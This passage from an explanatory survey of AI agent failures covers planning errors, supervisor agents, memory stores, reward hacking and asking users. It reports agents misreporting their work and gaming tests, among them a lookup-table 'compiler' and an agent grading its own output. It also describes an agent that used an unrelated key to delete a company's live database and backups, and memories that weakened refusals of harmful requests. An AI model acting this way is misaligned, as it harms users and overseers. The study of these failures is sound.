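| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task limits and success criteria fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 38 | 14 |
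| Record of where each stored fact came from | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |

Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

These counts leave out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered, so the study cannot show how often agents ignore contradictory evidence in general. It also reports that no response fully removed the mistaken belief or state, but this is largely because Wang and colleagues chose mistakes whose effects lasted until the failure. In some of these runs, agents had repaired other errors. No person checked the annotations, although 52 of the 88 starting points fell within one step of the point that human labelers had marked as decisive. The controls are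 also untested, because nobody reran the agents with them in place.

Some failures had nothing to do with an agent's reasoning. A simple text search found that in 26 of 58 runs from one system, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given.

### New plans built on old mistakes

In these runs, agents often planned a different next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so they repeated the same loop in a different form. Once a false belief is in the plan or the notes, an agent can treat it as an established fact when it later reflects, and each summary that repeats the belief makes it look better supported. Agents retained and reused mistaken information in 74 of the 95 runs.

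Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Those reports would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, but the agent never checked.

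Plans can also become outdated when a temporary choice stays in place after the reason for it has gone. In the Bun port, an agent set a storage limit to a placeholder value and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. The placeholder was still in the finished code, where it cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

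Sometimes the observation itself is wrong. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents solving grid puzzles. A planner sets the next sub-goal, and an actor carries it out or reports that it is blocked so that the planner can revise the plan. Li and colleagues had both agents describe the same scene in a fixed format and used a program to compare the descriptions. These conflicted at least once in 85% of the failed runs analyzed. When GPT-5.6-sol filled both roles, its two descriptions differed at 41.6% of handoffs with screenshots, but at only 2.5% with the scene given as text. Much of the disagreement therefore came from misreading images.

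These misreadings kept the agents from replanning. When a sub-goal was blocked, GPT-5.6-sol as the actor correctly returned control to the planner in 0.4% of cases. It did so in 94.5% of cases when a stronger observer, Claude Opus 5, gave it relevant facts about the scene. Random statements in the same format had no such effect. The facts may have made it nearly explicit that the path was blocked, but the result still suggests that the actor could respond correctly once it had accurate information. Li and colleagues also paused the game whenever the two agents disagreed and had them discuss the disputed facts. In one set of puzzles, this raised the success rate of a pair of GPT-5.6 models from 38.6% to 54.4%.

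### A supervisor for a running worker

An agent deep in a task has a context full of its own attempts, which may make a bad strategy harder to recognize. In *PILOT in the Loop*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a second agent watch for trouble. This supervisor starts one or more workers and stays connected to them. A worker can send a progress report and continue, or ask a question and wait for the answer. The supervisor also receives errors and inactivity alerts, and reads the relevant part of a worker's trajectory when something looks wrong. It can then send guidance for the worker's next turn or stop the worker. Workers keep their failed attempts and long tool outputs in their own contexts, so the supervisor's context stays short.

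Xiao and colleagues used the same model for both supervisor and worker, and compared PILOT with several other harnesses, including Pi, the single-agent harness they built PILOT on. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, and the two SWE-bench sets contain repairs to existing software. The percentages are averages of two runs.

| Tasks solved | Pi | PILOT |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GLM-5.1 | 65.7% | 71.9% |
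| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi-K2.6 | 66.9% | 71.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GLM-5.1 | 69.8% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9% | 73.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GLM-5.1 | 51.8% | 54.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Kimi-K2.6 | 59.1% | 65.1% |

In one task, the worker had to write a program to beat five others in a programming game. It spent more than 20 minutes adjusting a design that kept producing ties. The supervisor told it to find a proven published program and test that against the actual opponents, and the result met every target. In another task, the supervisor noticed that a calculation split across several processors added the same term once per processor instead of once overall.

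It is unclear how much of the gain came from such corrections, because Xiao and colleagues did not test PILOT with the steering switched off. They did read the successful Terminal-Bench runs and count those in which the worker followed a specific correction and succeeded because of it. These made up 2.3% of successes with GLM-5.1 and 10.6% with Kimi-K2.6, and none were on easy tasks. For GLM-5.1, that is only about 1.7% of all runs, too few to account for the 6.2-point gain over Pi. The rest of the gain may have come from the separate contexts, the use of several workers or chance. For Kimi-K2.6, it is about 7.6% of all runs, which could account for the whole 4.4-point gain. PILOT can also save lessons for later tasks, but each run in this comparison started without any.

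### When the situation changes while the agent thinks

Most of these tests use problems, such as puzzles, that don't change while the agent reasons. A market price, a moving robot's position or a folder that other agents are editing may change in that time, so longer thinking can produce a plan that is better reasoned but out of date.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let *q*(*T*) be the chance that a plan is good after *T* minutes of thought if nothing changes, and suppose that changes serious enough to ruin the plan arrive at random at a rate of μ per minute. The chance that the plan works is then

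*q*(*T*) × e^(−μ*T*).

More thinking helps only while *q* grows at a proportional rate faster than μ. Suppose a plan made in half a minute is good 60% of the time and one made in five minutes is good 90% of the time. If a serious change comes every ten minutes on average, the quick plan works 57% of the time and the careful one 55%. If changes come once an hour on average, the quick plan works 60% of the time and the careful one 83%. To decide how long to think, the agent therefore has to estimate how fast its surroundings change.

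An agent can reduce this overhead if, just before acting, it checks the few facts its plan depends on. It can also divide the work, as PILOT does, so that a worker keeps acting while a supervisor considers the strategy. PILOT's supervisor can interrupt a worker to stop it, but its guidance has to wait until the worker finishes its current turn.

An agent can also think while it waits for an experiment to finish. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning during each experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment ended. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping the experiment early, which gave it something definite to compare with the results. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing time and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no real gain. TasteVal's computing budget also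 did not run down while the model thought between experiments, so the result is of little use for judging situations in which delay does harm.

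## Keeping lessons for later tasks

The invoice agent's last step was to save a note about postal codes, which can help a later run only if it reaches that run's context. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the process as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)]),

where x is the new task, M is the store of saved text, M(x) is the part of it that the harness selects for this task, θ stands for the model's weights, and y is the agent's output. Only M changes from run to run.

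Many harnesses select entries by their similarity to the new task. They convert the task and each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and pick the entries whose embeddings are closest to the task's. A harness can also follow a fixed rule, such as loading every note saved in the folder where the agent is working.

### What an agent can keep

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes records of events, general rules and executable skills. The invoice agent could save a record that one order crashed the program because its postal code was missing. It could save a rule to check for missing address fields before suspecting the dates. Or it could save a skill, such as a script that creates test orders with missing fields. An agent or a person can also change the harness, for example by adding a review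 step. This affects every later run, even if nothing in the store resembles the task.

Reflexion used its lessons mainly to retry the same task, while *Voyager* (2023) built up skills for new tasks in the video game Minecraft. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes it, one part of the system proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and inventory, a second writes a program to carry it out, and a third checks the result. If the program fails, the system tries again using the checker's comments. If it works, the program goes into a library, where later programs can build on it. Voyager could also use its library in a new Minecraft world. Minecraft makes skills easier to check and reuse, because a program for making a sword visibly works or fails and the game's rules stay the same. Later systems mostly store advice in words, which is harder to check.

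### ReasoningBank

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store short lessons about strategy.

1. The harness finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the new task.
3. The same model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the correct answer.
4. It writes up to three lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. A success yields strategies to repeat, and a failure yields mistakes to avoid.
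5. The harness adds the lessons to the store. It never merges or deletes any.

In one test, an agent without memory looked for a customer's first purchase among the recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a stored lesson, the agent opened the full order history and found the right date.

On 684 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. It also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on a set of software repairs from 54.0% to 57.4%. Total token use grew by only about 4.3%, because shorter runs offset some of the tokens used to judge attempts and write lessons.

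Ouyang and colleagues tested the parts of their memory system on 187 shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rate was 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures too, though the last two differ by only six tasks. Retrieving lessons from more past tasks lowered the success rate, to 46.0% with two tasks and 44.4% with four. The model judged its own attempts correctly only 72.7% of the time, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

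### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps one growing playbook in the context. A Generator attempts a task, a Reflector extracts lessons from the trajectory, and a Curator turns them into short entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful. An ordinary program then adds the new entries, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

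No model rewrites the whole playbook, because a rewrite can delete most of its contents. In an earlier method, a model rewrote its notes after every task. At step 60 the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the model had cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no notes.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. The agents used DeepSeek-V3.1, and each score below is the average of four measures of success.

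| Version | AppWorld score |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 42.4% |
| ACE with no Reflector and one pass through the training tasks | 55.1% |
| ACE with a Reflector and one pass | 56.8% |
| Full ACE, with up to five passes | 59.4% |

Updating entry by entry mattered more than either of those parts. On AppWorld's normal tasks, the score was 53.3% without a playbook, 56.9% with ACE but no entry-by-entry updates, and 70.3% with those updates. ACE also raised the score of a newer model, GPT-5.1, on those tasks from 54.2% to 65.8% as the model learned during the test.

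ACE can learn without correct answers if running the code shows what worked. Full ACE still scored 57.2% on AppWorld this way. Labeling financial documents provides no such signal, and learning without correct answers during the test lowered accuracy on that task from 70.7% to 67.3%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also revises the procedure for updating the context. Its method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

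### One client's correction, another client's mistake

A person's correction may apply only to that person, while a lesson from a benchmark usually applies to the next task in that benchmark. Suppose an agency uses the invoice agent for several shops. The first shop's owner says that overseas orders often have no postal code and that the agent should leave the line blank. The agent saves "If an order has no postal code, leave the line blank", which leaves out whose rule it is and that it was about overseas orders.

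A month later, a second shop asks the agency to fix invoices that crash when the postal code is missing. The request closely resembles the first, so a similarity search puts the note at the top. But this shop delivers only within its own country, where a missing code means the customer made a mistake, and it wants to hold those orders. The agent leaves the line blank, the crash disappears, and parcels go out with incomplete addresses.

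| Field | What the note should record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The first shop's owner, answering a question about invoices | Shows the agent that the second owner never asked for this |
| Scope | The first shop, overseas orders only | Lets the harness withhold the note from the second shop |
| Date | The day of the correction | Would not prevent this mistake, but prompts a check if the first shop's practice may have changed |
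| Who may revoke it | The first shop's owner | Would not prevent this mistake, but stops the second owner's complaint from deleting a rule that is right for the first shop |

The scope field would have prevented the error most directly, provided the harness checked it before loading the note. The source field would have given the agent a reason to ask.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) recommends that notes record the task, the occasion and who granted a permission, so that a one-time request does not become a standing rule. It also suggests that the harness ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores each rule with conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it, and checks the rule's scope before applying it. A language model does this check, so the system can still misjudge whether two clients are alike.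 *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes also recording where each memory was later used, so the agency would know which invoices to recheck.

### Less safe after harmless work

Stored lessons can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B distill strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

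Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In one example, refunds had earned high ratings, so the agent offered a refund that nobody had requested. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. None did so without the histories. They wrote the histories to create this conflict, so the rate does not show how often it would arise in ordinary use. But in a simulation of 100 customer conversations, one agent developed the problem on its own. Its behavior was stable until about round 60, then broke down after a customer gave a high rating for an unjustified refund.

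Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts could explain such changes. Agents used ReasoningBank to build memories from harmless web tasks, then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the experimenters replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length.

| Harmful web requests carried out | No memory | With memories | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
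| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Lessons from completed tasks cover how to do a task but rarely when to refuse one. However, some of the increase in unsafe behavior reflects greater competence. In household tests, Zhao and colleagues attributed 39% of Claude's newly unsafe responses mainly to memories that helped it format its commands correctly. Adding memories of refusals limited the rise in harmful actions, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks.

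*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed misleading memories with correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27.3% of first-round questions without memory and 67.0% with it. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticized caution, the rate reached 80.0% by the third round. The evidence that memory makes models less safe is much weaker for tasks with tools, where Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of first-round cases without memory and 77.1% with it, so memory does not explain those failures.

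These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *The Memory Trap* includes newer models, including GPT-5.6, and also finds that agents overgeneralize from harmless interactions. However, its sessions were short and scripted, and each test task was designed to fall outside the memory's scope.

### Changes in text, harness and weights

Shao and colleagues also studied other ways agents change. In one experiment, an automated search improved a coding agent's harness by having the agent write three answers and combine them through a selection step. Although nothing in the new harness looked dangerous, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the selection step could favor a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

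Other experiments changed models' weights by training them on problems they had generated themselves. Safety declined gradually during training, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Stored text is easier to inspect and reverse than a change in weights. A person can read the note about postal codes, delete it and run the agent without it. Undoing a change in weights means restoring an earlier copy of the model or training it again. Developers can also add a warning to the context beside the memories. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

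### Reviewing, expiring and rolling back memories

Review can remove much of the harm if the reviewer has good evidence. Xie and colleagues gave agents web search and a tool for correcting misleading memories. With these tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. Under three rounds of biased feedback, the tools reduced its final rate from 80% to 30%, but GPT-5's fell only from 78% to 46%.

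Checking memories at the moment of use also helps when the world has changed. In the navigation tests in *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o succeeded in 14.4% of runs when it relied on outdated memories and 28.8% when it had none. Removing entries known to be outdated raised success by 18 to 24 percentage points.

Automatic expiry has the opposite risk of removing old memories that are still correct. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tested a filter that drops memories labeled as outdated. With perfect labels, the filter raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.9 points on facts that newer ones had replaced, but it lowered that score by 23.5 points at the highest rate of labeling errors tested. The filter became harmful in five of the six kinds of question, though each kind had only 34 examples.

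An agent could instead retire memories that do not help. In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) counts how often each memory accompanies success or failure. In a synthetic test of 10,000 episodes, the resulting ranking closely matched the memories' true usefulness (correlation 0.89). But the counts are useful only if success is defined well. If high customer ratings count as success, the refund rule would look like one of the agent's best memories.

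An agent may keep using a memory after someone has revoked it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. None enforced the revocation by default. The old policy could rank above the new one in the search results and lead the agent to an unsafe action. Shen and colleagues built a guard that keeps revoked records from reaching the agent.

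Deleting the original note may not be enough either, because the agent may already have used it in a summary or plan. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user restore the whole memory to an earlier version with a plain-language request, but this also discards any good lessons saved since then. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) traces what the agent derived from a deleted record and replays only the affected steps. The result matched a full reset while using a fraction of the resources. Such measurements are rare. Of 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed in June, only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

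Even after a memory is corrected, the agent may not act on it. In one set of hard tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the harness retrieved the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. So after correcting the postal code note, the agency would still need to check the next invoices.

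## When adjusting to feedback misses the purpose

Feedback moves an agent toward whatever the feedback measures. In the customer-service simulation, an agent learned from a high rating to offer refunds that customers were not owed. The same can happen within a single run, without saved memories, if the agent keeps revising its work until a score goes up. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score stands for. In-context reward hacking happens while the model's weights stay fixed, because the scores and comments in the context steer each revision. An agent can do this without drifting from its assigned goal, since it may have been instructed to pursue the score.

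### Three revisions of the invoice program

Suppose the shop received 100 orders last month and the program failed to invoice 12 of them, all of which lacked postal codes. The agent judges its revisions by 20 tests. These check that the program runs to the end and that its totals are right, but not that every order gets an invoice. One test is out of date and fails if an invoice has a blank postal code line.

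| Revision | Tests passed (proxy) | Correct invoices (true value) |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accepts missing codes from one country | 16 of 20 | 93 of 100 |
| B. Leaves the line blank whenever the code is missing | 19 of 20 | 100 of 100 |
| C. Skips any order that causes an error | 20 of 20 | 88 of 100 |

If the agent tries only A and B, the better program gets the higher score. If it also tries C and chooses by score, the owner gets a program that sends no more correct invoices than the original did. This program is arguably worse than the original, because there is no longer a crash to alert the owner to the 12 missing invoices. The tests were always a poor measure of C, but this did no harm until the agent tried C and chose by score.

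More attempts make such a find more likely. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing something like C, the chance of at least one is 18% after 10 attempts and 87% after 100. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent usually builds on its best version so far, so one exploit can shape all later attempts.

Random error in the score is less dangerous. Let the score be *s* = *v* + *e*, where *v* is the true value and *e* is an unrelated error that averages zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected true value of a revision with score *s* is

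*m* + (*s* − *m*) × σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σₑ²),

where *m* is the average value and the σ² terms are the variances of *v* and *e*. With equal variances, a revision that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. Picking the highest score still helps, though less than it seems to. For the work to get worse, whatever raises the score must also do damage, as skipping orders does.

### Essays revised for a model judge

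In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in language models without any training. They gave one model two roles. As judge, it marked a college application essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay in response. The model did this for five rounds on each of 23 human-written essays. The researchers also paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

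When GPT-3.5 both revised and judged the essays, the judge's marks climbed well above the human marks, which fell for the last version. Both sets of marks kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Another copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier exchange, gave marks close to the human ones, so the inflation did not come simply from using a model as judge. GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and the human marks for its essays were rising toward the end.

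Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's marks diverged clearly from the human marks when both roles saw the same number of rounds. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that giving the judge a different context from the author's may be an easy remedy. But with only 23 essays in each condition, a modest gap could have gone unnoticed, and they did not try a judge built on a different model.

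A single judge is also noisy. In one published sample run, the author returned an essay unchanged, yet the judge's mark for detail fell from 9 to 7. Using several judges reduces this noise, but it helps with shared mistakes only if the judges differ. Suppose three judges each accept a bad revision 20% of the time, and the agent needs all three to accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.8% of bad revisions get through, compared with 20% if they always make the same errors. Requiring all three to agree also means rejecting more good revisions. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, the panel rejects 27%.

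Pan and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment on side effects, led by Alexander Pan (a different Pan). A model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both could learn to game a task's specification just by reflecting on repeated attempts.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

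Software allows a more exact measurement, because experimenters can keep some tests from the agent. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The measure is

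gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

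| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup-table "compiler" | 97% | 0% |
| An earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| A database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first row is a real case similar to revision C. Codex had to write a compiler for the programming language C, and it first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines. Later in the run, it put the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. The search program that chose among Codex's versions kept the table because it scored 97%, while the genuine compiler scored 53%.

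Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, as with the database, each feature worked alone but could not share information with the others. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which stretches the term, because tests that combine features are harder and an honest but weak programmer would have a gap too. In either case, the visible tests overstate how much of the program works.

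More attempts did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, agents spent 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured the speed of the small program alone, and the hidden score measured the speed of training a whole model that used it. The gap between the shares of tasks that improved on the visible and hidden scores grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Some of this gap may have a harmless cause, since speeding up a small program makes little difference to training time if that program was not what slowed training down.

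In the same study, researchers had the agent review its history for signs that it was exploiting the score. A review after every new best score cut the rate of reward hacking on these tasks from 78.5% to 59.1%, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped with the graphics programs, while reviews after 10% or 20% did not. There is no obvious reason for 15% to work better, so chance probably played a part. These reviews add no new tests, and the agent's rewards still come from the old ones.

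Adding harder visible tests also had mixed results. On one database task, tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9, but the task has only 11 hidden tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points.

Hidden tests can also miss errors. The developers of Claude's C Compiler had checked it against more than 900 valid programs. It failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests in *SpecBench*, nearly all because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. Hidden tests that also used only valid programs would have missed this. A test is also no longer effectively hidden if the agent sees its score after every revision and uses it to choose between revisions. The shop owner would do better to set aside a few real orders and test the finished program on them only before accepting it.

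### An agent that graded its own work

Sometimes an agent has no useful score to begin with, so it invents one. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case, in which an agent had 12 hours to combine several noisy 3D scans, taken from different positions, into one complete scene. The only check it could run was on the format of its output.

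The agent, running on Qwen3.5-27B, moved the other scans toward the first one and kept only the points close to it. It then measured how well the result agreed with the first scan. The average score was 0.8994 out of 1, which the agent described as excellent, and it stopped after 12.1 minutes. Its measure could not detect surfaces that were visible only in the other scans, and its method had discarded many of them. The proxy did harm after a single attempt because the high score led the agent to stop searching too early.

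Zou and colleagues trained a version of the model on 2,852 trajectories from long tasks and gave it the same task. An early version of its work also got a misleadingly high score, about 0.989 on a similar measure. The agent then looked at which scans its points came from and questioned whether the measure merely rewarded copying the first scan. It began leaving out one scan at a time and checking how well the rest covered the missing view. This exposed the gaps, and the agent kept revising until time ran out. On the hidden evaluation, the trained model scored 48.96 out of 100 and the original scored 21.93.

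An agent can make its own hidden test by leaving out a scan, but it will think of this only if it already doubts its measure. The comparison also used only one run per model, and the trained model took about 60 times as long, so the comparison cannot distinguish better judgment from persistence.

Ignoring scores would not solve the problem, as another task in the same set shows. The original model worked for more than 11 hours on routes for a warehouse robot and found a solution that needed 286 button presses on average. It then removed the feature that made the solution efficient and submitted one that needed 466. The visible score was a good guide here, and keeping the best-scoring version would have preserved the more efficient solution, although the same rule selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

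### An obstacle treated as a fault to fix

An error message can mean that something is broken or that the agent has tried to do something it isn't allowed to do. An agent that measures progress by whether the error goes away will treat both alike. When the shop owner refused to let the invoice agent install a package, the refusal was information about what the owner would accept. If the agent had found another way to install the same package, it would have ignored that information.

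A much more serious case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials did not match. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* quotes Crane as saying that it decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The key was meant for managing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deletion. The agent deleted the volume with a single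 request, which took nine seconds and required no confirmation.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage among the consequences. Even leaving aside the lost data, guessing instead of asking was a poor risk. If guessing would have saved ten minutes and a wrong guess meant losing 1,800, it was worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong was below about 0.6%.

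The agent already had rules against destructive actions. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had broken those rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A model generates such an explanation afterward from what is in its context, so the explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the deletion shows that a written rule can fail when nothing outside the model enforces it.

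Limits on authority do not depend on the agent's judgment. A key that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups at another provider would have reduced the harm. Railway reported that it had recovered the data and has added a delay before deletions take effect. A delay is useful because agents act faster than people can step in. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds that September.

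These limits control which operations an agent can perform, but the agent can still use a permitted operation unwisely. For example, an agent with permission to edit invoices can still ruin them. Tighter permissions also lead to more refusals, and the agent may try to get around each one.

### When the person's approval is the score

A person's approval is also a proxy for whether the work is correct. The shop owner can approve a wrong invoice or object to a right one, so an agent that revises until the objections stop will sometimes undo correct work.

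Whether an agent should give way to an objection depends partly on how often the agent is right. Suppose 95% of its results are correct, and the owner objects to 80% of the wrong results and 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 results, the owner objects to 40 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so about 70% of the objections are mistaken. If only 60% of the results were correct, about 16% of the objections would be mistaken. Always giving way therefore does more damage when the agent is more reliable, for the same reason that rechecking does more damage when most answers are already right.

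Some of the experiments described earlier come close to measuring this. GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers when prompted to look for problems in them, and leading models of 2025 often repeated harmful actions that had earned high ratings. But none of those tests had a user wrongly dispute finished work partway through a long job, so they do not show how often agents give way in that situation.

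The agent can respond differently depending on whether an objection is a factual claim or a decision. "This total is wrong" is a claim it can check by repeating the calculation and showing the owner each step. "Leave the postal code blank" is a decision about how the shop works, which the owner has the authority to make. Many objections mix the two. For example, an owner may call a correctly added total wrong because the invoice leaves out a discount the agent was never told about. Repeating the calculation won't reveal the missing discount, so the agent also needs to find out what total the owner expected and why.

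## Asking the person before guessing

The owner who called a correct total wrong was thinking of a discount they had not told the agent about. The agent could have found this out by asking before it started work. But every question takes the owner's time, and an agent that asks about everything saves the owner very little work.

### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose the owner writes, "Put the new delivery charges on the invoices." This could mean only invoices from now on, or it could include last week's invoices that customers haven't paid yet. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner means only new invoices. It should ask if

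*p* × *W* > *Q*,

where *p* is the chance that the likelier reading is wrong, *W* is the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and *Q* is the cost of asking. Here *p* is 20%, and a question costs five minutes. If a wrong guess means 60 minutes of rework, guessing costs 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the rework takes 10 minutes, guessing costs only two minutes on average, so it should go ahead. The break-even point is 25 minutes of rework.

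An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level treats both cases alike. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object to such thresholds for this reason. Their method weighs a question's expected benefit against the user's effort. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated, so that interpretations it considers 20% likely turn out to be right about 20% of the time. An agent that puts the risk of guessing wrong at 5% when it is really 20% will skip the question in the 60-minute case and lose seven minutes on average. The answer also has to make clear which interpretation is right. If only half the questions get a useful reply, the break-even point doubles to 50 minutes of rework.

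Finally, the rule applies only when rework can undo the mistake. When it can't, even a small chance of error justifies asking, as in the PocketOS case. While the agent waits for a reply, it may also be able to put off the choice by doing the work that both interpretations require, such as loading the new price list.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the rule in a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how good its next action would be after each one. It asks the question if the average result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than acting now. The value of acting now includes any correction the user might volunteer afterward,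 so REVOIR often doesn't ask when corrections are easy.

### Finding the gap and choosing the question

An agent first has to notice that a request has more than one reading. It can write down a few readings and compare the work each would require. If the work is the same, the ambiguity does no harm. A failed tool call can also show that the request left something out. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate clarifier model responds to such a failure by asking the user for the missing detail.

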